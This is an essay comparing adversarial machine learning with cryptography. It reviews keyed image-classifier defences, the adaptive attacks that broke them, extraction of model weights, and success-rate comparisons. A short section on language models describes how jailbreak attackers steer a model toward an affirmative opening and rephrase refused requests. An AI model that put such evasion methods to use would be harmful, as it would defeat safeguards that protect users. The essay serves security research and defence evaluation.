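### Publishing the design

Publishing a design is as useful for finding flaws in classifiers as in ciphers. Carlini needed the designers' code to show that changing one line of it defeats Sabre. Secrecy may still hinder an attacker, but under Kerckhoffs's principle a designer must not depend on keeping anything secret except the key.

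Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much it helps to keep secret whether a model is defended. They studied attackers who cannot query the target and must therefore make adversarial examples on a substitute model, either an ordinary network or a defended one. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better on average when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, ordinary substitutes lowered accuracy by 49 points more than the best defended substitute did. Against defended models, even the worst defended substitute lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than the ordinary ones did. On ImageNet the two gaps were 25 and 1.7 points.

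Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a company can sometimes gain by concealing whether it defends its model. But an attacker who can submit two pictures, one made on a defended substitute model and one on an undefended substitute, doesn't need to know which kind the company uses. Most of the benefit of secrecy also goes to companies with no defence, since matching the substitute to the company's model matters much less when that model is defended. The experiment is more useful as a criticism of earlier tests, which used only undefended substitutes. Fenaux and colleagues found that this could understate the damage to accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

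Cryptography's practice of attacking designs openly for years is harder to copy. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini contrasts AES, which he calls "basically perfect" after less than six years, with adversarial-example defences, which were still failing after more than six. Attackers of AES candidates concentrated on fifteen fixed designs and then on five, and NIST dropped the ones that failed. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini counts over nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years, and most of the defences in them never faced an outside attacker. The main exceptions are the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, which many people attacked for years.

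### A secret key inside the classifier

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, but most image classifiers don't have one. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed adding one. Their defence rearranges the pixels of every picture in the same secret order and trains an ordinary network on the rearranged pictures. The attacker may know the design, the training data and the label the classifier gives any picture, but not the key, the weights or the network's internal computations. Taran and colleagues imagine a separate key for each self-driving car.

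They tested the idea on 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothes. The table gives error rates. The smallest-change attack is Carlini and Wagner's, in three versions.

| Data and attack | Ordinary network, attacked | Keyed network, no attack | Keyed network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest change | 100% | 3.0% | 8.6% to 14.5% |
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 92.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
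| Fashion-MNIST, smallest change | 99.9% to 100% | 11.5% | 12.1% to 13.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast gradient sign | 60.6% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

The attacks were a weak test of the keyed classifier because the adversarial examples apparently came from ordinary networks. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary of the network it targets, so its examples often fail on other networks. Consistent with this, the crude single-step attack did more damage to the keyed classifier than the stronger attack did.

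Taran and colleagues argue that nobody could guess the key, which is the secret order of the pixels. A picture of 784 pixels has 784! possible orders, about 10^1930, far more than the 2^128 keys of AES. But an attacker may not need the key. If the dog-and-truck classifier used this defence, it would compute w′·P(x) + b, where P rearranges the values of the picture x. This equals w·x + b, where w holds the same weights in the original order. The keyed classifier therefore computes a function that an ordinary linear classifier could also have learned, and has exactly the same adversarial examples. In deep networks that look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, rearranging the pixels destroys those patterns. This makes the networks less accurate, but there is no reason to expect them to be more robust.

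### Attacks that do without the key

Two years later, in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) tested the scheme of Taran and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that use only the scores a model returns. The attacks succeeded 98.8% to 99.7% of the time at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The keyed network also classified only 65.16% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.45% for an ordinary network.

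AprilPyone and Kiya had earlier proposed a less disruptive scheme that rearranges values only within small blocks. It kept 91.84% clean accuracy, but the same three attacks broke it just as thoroughly. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) had tested the scheme against an attacker who picks a key at random, runs PGD with it and then undoes the rearrangement. A four-by-four-pixel colour block has 48 values, which can be ordered in about 2^203 ways, so the random key was almost certain to be wrong. The test therefore measured how hard the key was to guess, but the later attackers did not try to guess it.

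AprilPyone and Kiya next proposed a vote among nine keyed networks, and the three attacks succeeded against it less than 9% of the time. Most of this protection probably comes from misleading scores rather than from the keys. Only one network's scores are public, but all nine networks vote on the label, so the attacker follows the scores of a network with one vote in nine. When all nine networks used blocks two pixels wide, the strongest attack succeeded 58% of the time. Giving the public network much larger blocks than the others cut this to 8.9%. They did not report an attack that uses only the final label, which would be the obvious way to avoid the misleading scores.

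Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, considered an attacker who has the classifier's weights but not the key. Without the key, the attacker cannot transform a picture correctly, and so cannot even run the classifier. Their solution is to train a replacement for the secret step. If f is the keyed classifier with its weights frozen, the attacker looks for a small network h that minimises

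the average over (x, y) of L( f(h(x)), y ).

The network h learns to turn ordinary pictures into inputs that f classifies correctly. It need not resemble the secret transformation. The attacker then runs PGD on f(h(x)), where every step has a usable gradient, and submits the results to the real system. This reduced the accuracy of a block-rearranging defence from 96.98% to 0%. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), which proposed that defence, had tested it against several adaptive attacks, including some that first estimated the key. Taran and colleagues had considered a trained bypass in 2018 and ruled it out because their attacker could not see inside the system. Rusu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who has the weights. Kerckhoffs's principle requires this assumption unless the weights are part of the key.

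Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence. For each picture, it trains a tiny network to output the right colour at every pixel position, starting from random weights determined by a secret 64-bit number. It stops the training early and gives the classifier the values in the tiny network's middle layer instead of the picture. This changes the picture much more thoroughly than rearranging its pixels. The classifier kept 81.9% accuracy against adversarial examples from an ordinary network, 37.0% against examples from 23 substitute networks together, and 35.3% against the trained bypass. The researchers do not claim that the defence is robust, and the last figure is well below what adversarially trained networks kept at the time without a secret.

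When tested with 100,000 wrong keys, the classifier was right about 30% of the time on average and 57% of the time with the most accurate key, compared with 10% for guessing. Decrypting a message with a wrong AES key produces what looks like random noise, however close the key is to the right one, whereas even an arbitrary wrong key to this classifier gave the attacker some useful information.

### When the secret grows

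Later designers responded by keeping more of the defence secret. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) accepts that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier schemes. Its ImageNet defence retrains the first and last layers of a public network five times, each time on images rearranged with a different key, and picks one of the five versions at random for each query. The attacker knows the public middle of the network but not the keys or the retrained layers. Accuracy on clean images fell from 80.15% to 71.55%, and accuracy under transferred attacks was at least 64.7%.

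In the strongest test, the attacker uses their own keys to build copies of the defence and averages the gradient over the copies. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with one copy, 10.9% with three and 14.8% with five. The rate was still rising at five copies, so an attacker who used more could probably do better. MaungMaung and colleagues themselves ask for more adaptive testing.

The newest scheme, from *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026), uses a key to detect adversarial examples. It multiplies each brightness value by a power of ten and rounds it to a neighbouring prime number, with one secret bit per value deciding whether to round up or down. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the picture's nearest neighbours among the rounded pictures with its neighbours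 inside an ordinary network.

The paper gives figures for a resolution of four decimal places, at which the key hides very little. The primes are then at most 0.0036 apart, which is less than one brightness level in a normal picture (1/255, or 0.0039). An attacker who guesses every secret bit wrongly still knows each rounded value to within one brightness level, and a budget of 8/255 is about nine times the largest possible error. If the detector works, it must be because of some other part of its design. Kaul and colleagues prove several theorems about the detector, but the evidence that it stops adaptive attackers comes from their own tests.

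A cipher under two different keys computes two functions with nothing visible in common, so knowing one doesn't help an attacker with the other. Keys help classifiers so little because any two accurate classifiers must agree on most pictures, whatever their keys, and the correct labels are public knowledge. An attacker with similar training data can therefore build a model that approximates the keyed one without learning its key. The approximation can be poor, as the weak transfer between Rusu and colleagues' keyed networks shows, but it doesn't have to be perfect for adversarial examples made with it to mislead the target on many pictures.

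### Weights make a poor key

Treating all of a model's weights as the key is a bad choice, because replacing them after a leak means training the model again, and because nobody designed them to stay hidden. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), Carlini points out that cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers that reveal nothing about the key, even to someone who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. A trained model also combines an input with secret weights to produce an output, but he says it would be "wildly surprising" if it happened to hide those weights equally well.

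He and others turned this intuition into an attack that borrows from differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers using pairs of slightly different inputs. If a neuron outputs a·x + b when this is positive and zero otherwise, its slope is zero on one side of the switching point and a on the other. An attacker who finds two nearby inputs on opposite sides can compare the slopes of the model's output and work out a, up to a scaling factor. Repeating this for every neuron recovers almost the whole network. The attack needs small networks and extremely precise inputs and outputs, so it does not directly threaten large commercial models.

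TraintoDefend, the first defence designed against this attack, trains neurons to resemble each other so that they switch at the same time and the attacker cannot tell them apart. Its designers showed only that the existing attack program failed against it. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) changed how the attack sorts its measurements, comparing both the direction of the weights and the constant b. With this change, the defence no longer stopped the attack on any model tested, even though the defended networks were the same.

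### One chance in 2^128 and one in two

In a 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compared the success rates that different fields allow an attacker, a comparison he credited to the computer scientist David Evans.

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Chance at which experts call it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
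| Computer systems | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ |

A single guess at a 128-bit key has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, and a cryptographer worries when an attack merely doubles that chance. In machine learning, a defence that fails half the time can count as a success, and experts call a defence broken only when it always fails.

The record CIFAR-10 model allows a newer figure. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under the best known attack. Of the pictures it gets right, the share that an attacker can spoil is

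1 − 73.71/93.68 ≈ 21.3%, or about 2^−2.2.

So the best defence has gained a little over one power of two since the talk's round number.

The 2⁻¹²⁸ is a probability over keys, while the 21.3% is a share of pictures. The defender draws a key at random, so every message has the same protection, and an attacker who makes a trillion guesses still has only about a 2⁻⁸⁸ chance of success. With pictures, the attack works every time on the vulnerable ones and has never worked on the others. An attacker with a copy of the model can find out which pictures are vulnerable before using any of them. Given ten unrelated, suitable pictures to choose from, the attacker has about a 91% chance of finding at least one that is vulnerable. The defender cannot fix this by drawing a new key, because the weakness lies in the model and the picture.

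The failure rates expected in cryptography are too low to measure on pictures. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so the smallest nonzero failure rate it can measure is about 2⁻¹³. Demonstrating a rate of 2⁻³² would take billions of labelled pictures. Even without an attacker, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is wrong on 0.5% of unaltered pictures, or about 2^−7.6, which is already far above the rate at which experts would call a computer system broken.

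Randomised smoothing has one probability of the kind used in cryptography, the 0.1% chance that unlucky noise makes a certificate false. Lowering that chance to 2⁻¹²⁸ would modestly reduce the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify, from 1.91 to about 1.56 (with σ = 0.5). This would make each certificate more reliable but would not increase the number of certified pictures, and the main problem is that this number is too low.

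Cryptographic security margins, like robust accuracy under attack, are provisional because they depend on the best attack known. SIKE's designers had also calculated an enormous margin, and it was lost in a day. AES-128 has so far lost less than two of its 128 bits of security.

### Smooth functions and scrambling functions

Images on a computer are already discrete, with 256 levels for each brightness value, so the difference from cryptography is not, as people often say, that images are continuous and cryptography deals in discrete bits. Making images coarser hasn't helped. Thermometer encoding failed, and when the third version of Sabre reduced its inputs to eight levels, Carlini broke it by attacking it as if the rounding did not exist.

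The important property is how the output responds to a small change in the input. On the dog-and-truck classifier, raising one input value by a single level moves the score by 0.02/255, or about 0.00008. This change is tiny but predictable, so an attacker can follow the gradient and tell at every step whether the picture is getting closer to the wrong label.

A good cipher gives an attacker no sign of how close a guessed key is to the right one. If someone flips one bit of a 128-bit block before encrypting it with AES, about 64 of the output bits change, in a pattern that looks random. Similarly, a guessed key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces output as meaningless as a guess with none correct. The only general method of attack is therefore to try the keys one by one.

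A classifier could not scramble its input in this way and still recognise new pictures. Recognising a new dog depends on its resemblance to dogs in the training data, and scrambling destroys that resemblance. Suppose a designer encrypts every training picture as a single block with a strong cipher and one fixed key, then trains a network on the results. Each encrypted picture looks like random noise, unrelated to the others. If the network could label new encrypted pictures better than by guessing, it would be using a pattern in the cipher's output, which would be an attack on the cipher. The designer could give the network the key so that it can decrypt first, but the rest of the network then works on ordinary pictures, and the attacker can use its gradients again.

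Training is also an obstacle. *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016) describes an experiment in which networks learned to hide messages from one another. It notes that standard cryptographic functions generally have no gradient, so they fit badly with the usual way of training networks.

Keyed classifiers scramble their inputs much less than a cipher does. Rearranging pixels keeps similar pictures similar, because a small change to a picture is just as small after the rearrangement. AprilPyone and Kiya found on CIFAR-10 that even this limited scrambling lowers accuracy.

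| Area within which the key rearranges values | Clean accuracy | Success of Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 2 pixels wide (nine networks) | 95.38% | 11.3% |
| Blocks 4 pixels wide (nine networks) | 93.17% | 10.4% |
| Blocks 8 pixels wide (nine networks) | 88.47% | 16.1% |
| Blocks 16 pixels wide (nine networks) | 79.63% | 16.5% |
| Whole picture (one network, Taran and colleagues) | 65.16% | 98.8% |

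AprilPyone and Kiya expected larger blocks to make the networks more robust. One of their three attacks succeeded less often against the largest blocks than against the smallest, but another, Square Attack, succeeded more often.

K-winners-take-all came close to scrambling only the meaningless details and responding smoothly to everything else, but attackers recovered the general trend beneath its sudden jumps. Any classifier that works must have such a trend. Garg and colleagues' construction avoids this problem only because its examples carry digital signatures, which photographs lack.

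No design can make an accurate classifier robust on every picture. Anyone can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a truck by changing one value by one level at a time. For pictures with 3,072 values, this takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps. If the classifier labels both the dog and the truck correctly, its label must change at some step, so two pictures that nobody could tell apart get different labels. A robust classifier can only keep these changes away from the pictures that matter. Ciphers don't have this limit because they never have to treat similar inputs alike.

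### What counts as the same picture

Keeping those places away from the pictures that matter requires knowing which changes leave a picture the same. Nobody has an exact rule for that, and the usual perturbation budgets only approximate one. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74 and is nearly invisible. Turning one black pixel white has almost the same length, 1.73, but leaves a white dot.

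This problem was Carlini's second reason for doubting that adversarial machine learning is where cryptography was in the 1990s. He showed a picture beside two altered versions, both at an L2 distance of 75 from the original, and concluded that "We are crypto pre-Shannon". In 1949 Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy exactly, as meaning that seeing the encrypted message does not change the probability of any possible original message. Cryptographers could then prove that a particular system had this property. By this analogy, robustness researchers can prove statements about a limit of 8/255, but they lack a definition of what the limit is supposed to represent. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini adds a third reason, that classifiers also lose accuracy when the data changes naturally, without an attacker.

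In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 essay on the site Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compares machine learning security to cryptanalysis in the 1990s, when attacks were easy and soon broke new designs. Cryptography settled down as researchers came to understand how attack and defence interact, and he expects machine learning to do the same. He admits that the comparison is limited, because machine learning is mathematically much less sound.

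Later events support half of Schneier's forecast. Methods for testing defences have matured, but the defences have not matured in the same way, and attackers can still mislead commercial models, though he expected this to become less common. Carlini's diagnosis explains the difference better. Cryptographers in the 1990s had weak designs but knew what a strong one had to achieve.

Schneier's practical advice holds either way. Most attackers avoid the mathematics of a cipher and break into the computer that runs it. Someone who wants a model to mistake a turtle for a gun could break into the system and swap the two labels, which would defeat even a perfectly robust classifier. Schneier on Security acknowledges, however, that adversarial examples are safer for an attacker than breaking in, because they use the system as its owner intended, by sending it an input.

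### Text instead of images

If smoothness makes models hard to defend, text might be easier to defend than images, since it consists of separate words. An audience member suggested this to Carlini after the talk in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, and he agreed that it might be a lot easier. An image can have a million values that vary almost continuously, while a text may have a thousand words or word fragments, each from a list of about a hundred thousand. He worried more about testing defences, because he thought nobody could judge a defence for a language model as reliably as he can judge one for images.

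Defences for language models are harder to test than defences for image classifiers. An attacker of an image classifier has an exact goal, which is a wrong label, and a loss that measures progress towards it. There is no agreed formula for whether a model has given instructions for building a bomb, and even if there were, a yes-or-no answer couldn't guide a search. Attackers sometimes succeed by instead making the model more likely to begin its reply with a phrase that agrees to the request. They also have to search among separate words, where gradients are a much poorer guide than they are for pixels. A failed attack on a text defence is therefore even weaker evidence of security than a failed attack on an image defence.

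Text is smaller than an image, but there are still too many possible texts to check them all. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts, more than the number of allowed versions of a CIFAR-10 image. Unlike a cipher, which scrambles its input, a language model has to respond to similar requests in similar ways, so an attacker who is refused can rephrase the request and learn from the reply. In the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than an automated search. This result fits Carlini's view that good tests are hard to find, and it gives little support to the hope that text is easier to defend.

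### Long scrutiny and hard problems

A reduction moves trust from a new design to an old problem that many people have failed to solve. Even decades of failure don't prove that a problem is hard. The 3SUM problem, for example, asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and after decades of work researchers had improved it only slightly. Many of them assumed that no method could lower the exponent, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network needs about n³ steps. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.

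Reductions also spread the consequences of a new algorithm, so a system whose security depends on a famous problem is at risk if someone solves that problem. Researchers had proved that if one problem about triangles in networks was easy, 3SUM and shortest paths would be easier too. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, and many regarded its hardness as one of the most reliable assumptions in the field. The new algorithm solves a version of the problem, and the same reductions now give faster methods for dozens of others.

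Researchers had more evidence to go on than a problem's age. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that 3SUM and shortest paths had long had fast solutions in more powerful theoretical models of computing. The satisfiability problem behind another standard hypothesis has no such solutions, and their method doesn't affect it. There had been a similar hint about SIKE, whose public data included extra information about the secret that isn't part of the general mathematical problem. The attack used that information.

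No deployed cipher depends on the two refuted hypotheses, and the improvement is tiny. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would cut the number of steps by about 1%, if the new method did not also have an enormous fixed overhead. Cryptographers choose keys long enough to stay secure against far larger speedups. Photographs have no key to lengthen, and nobody has reduced the robustness of an image classifier to any problem of this kind, so the only evidence its designers have is the record of attacks on the classifier itself.
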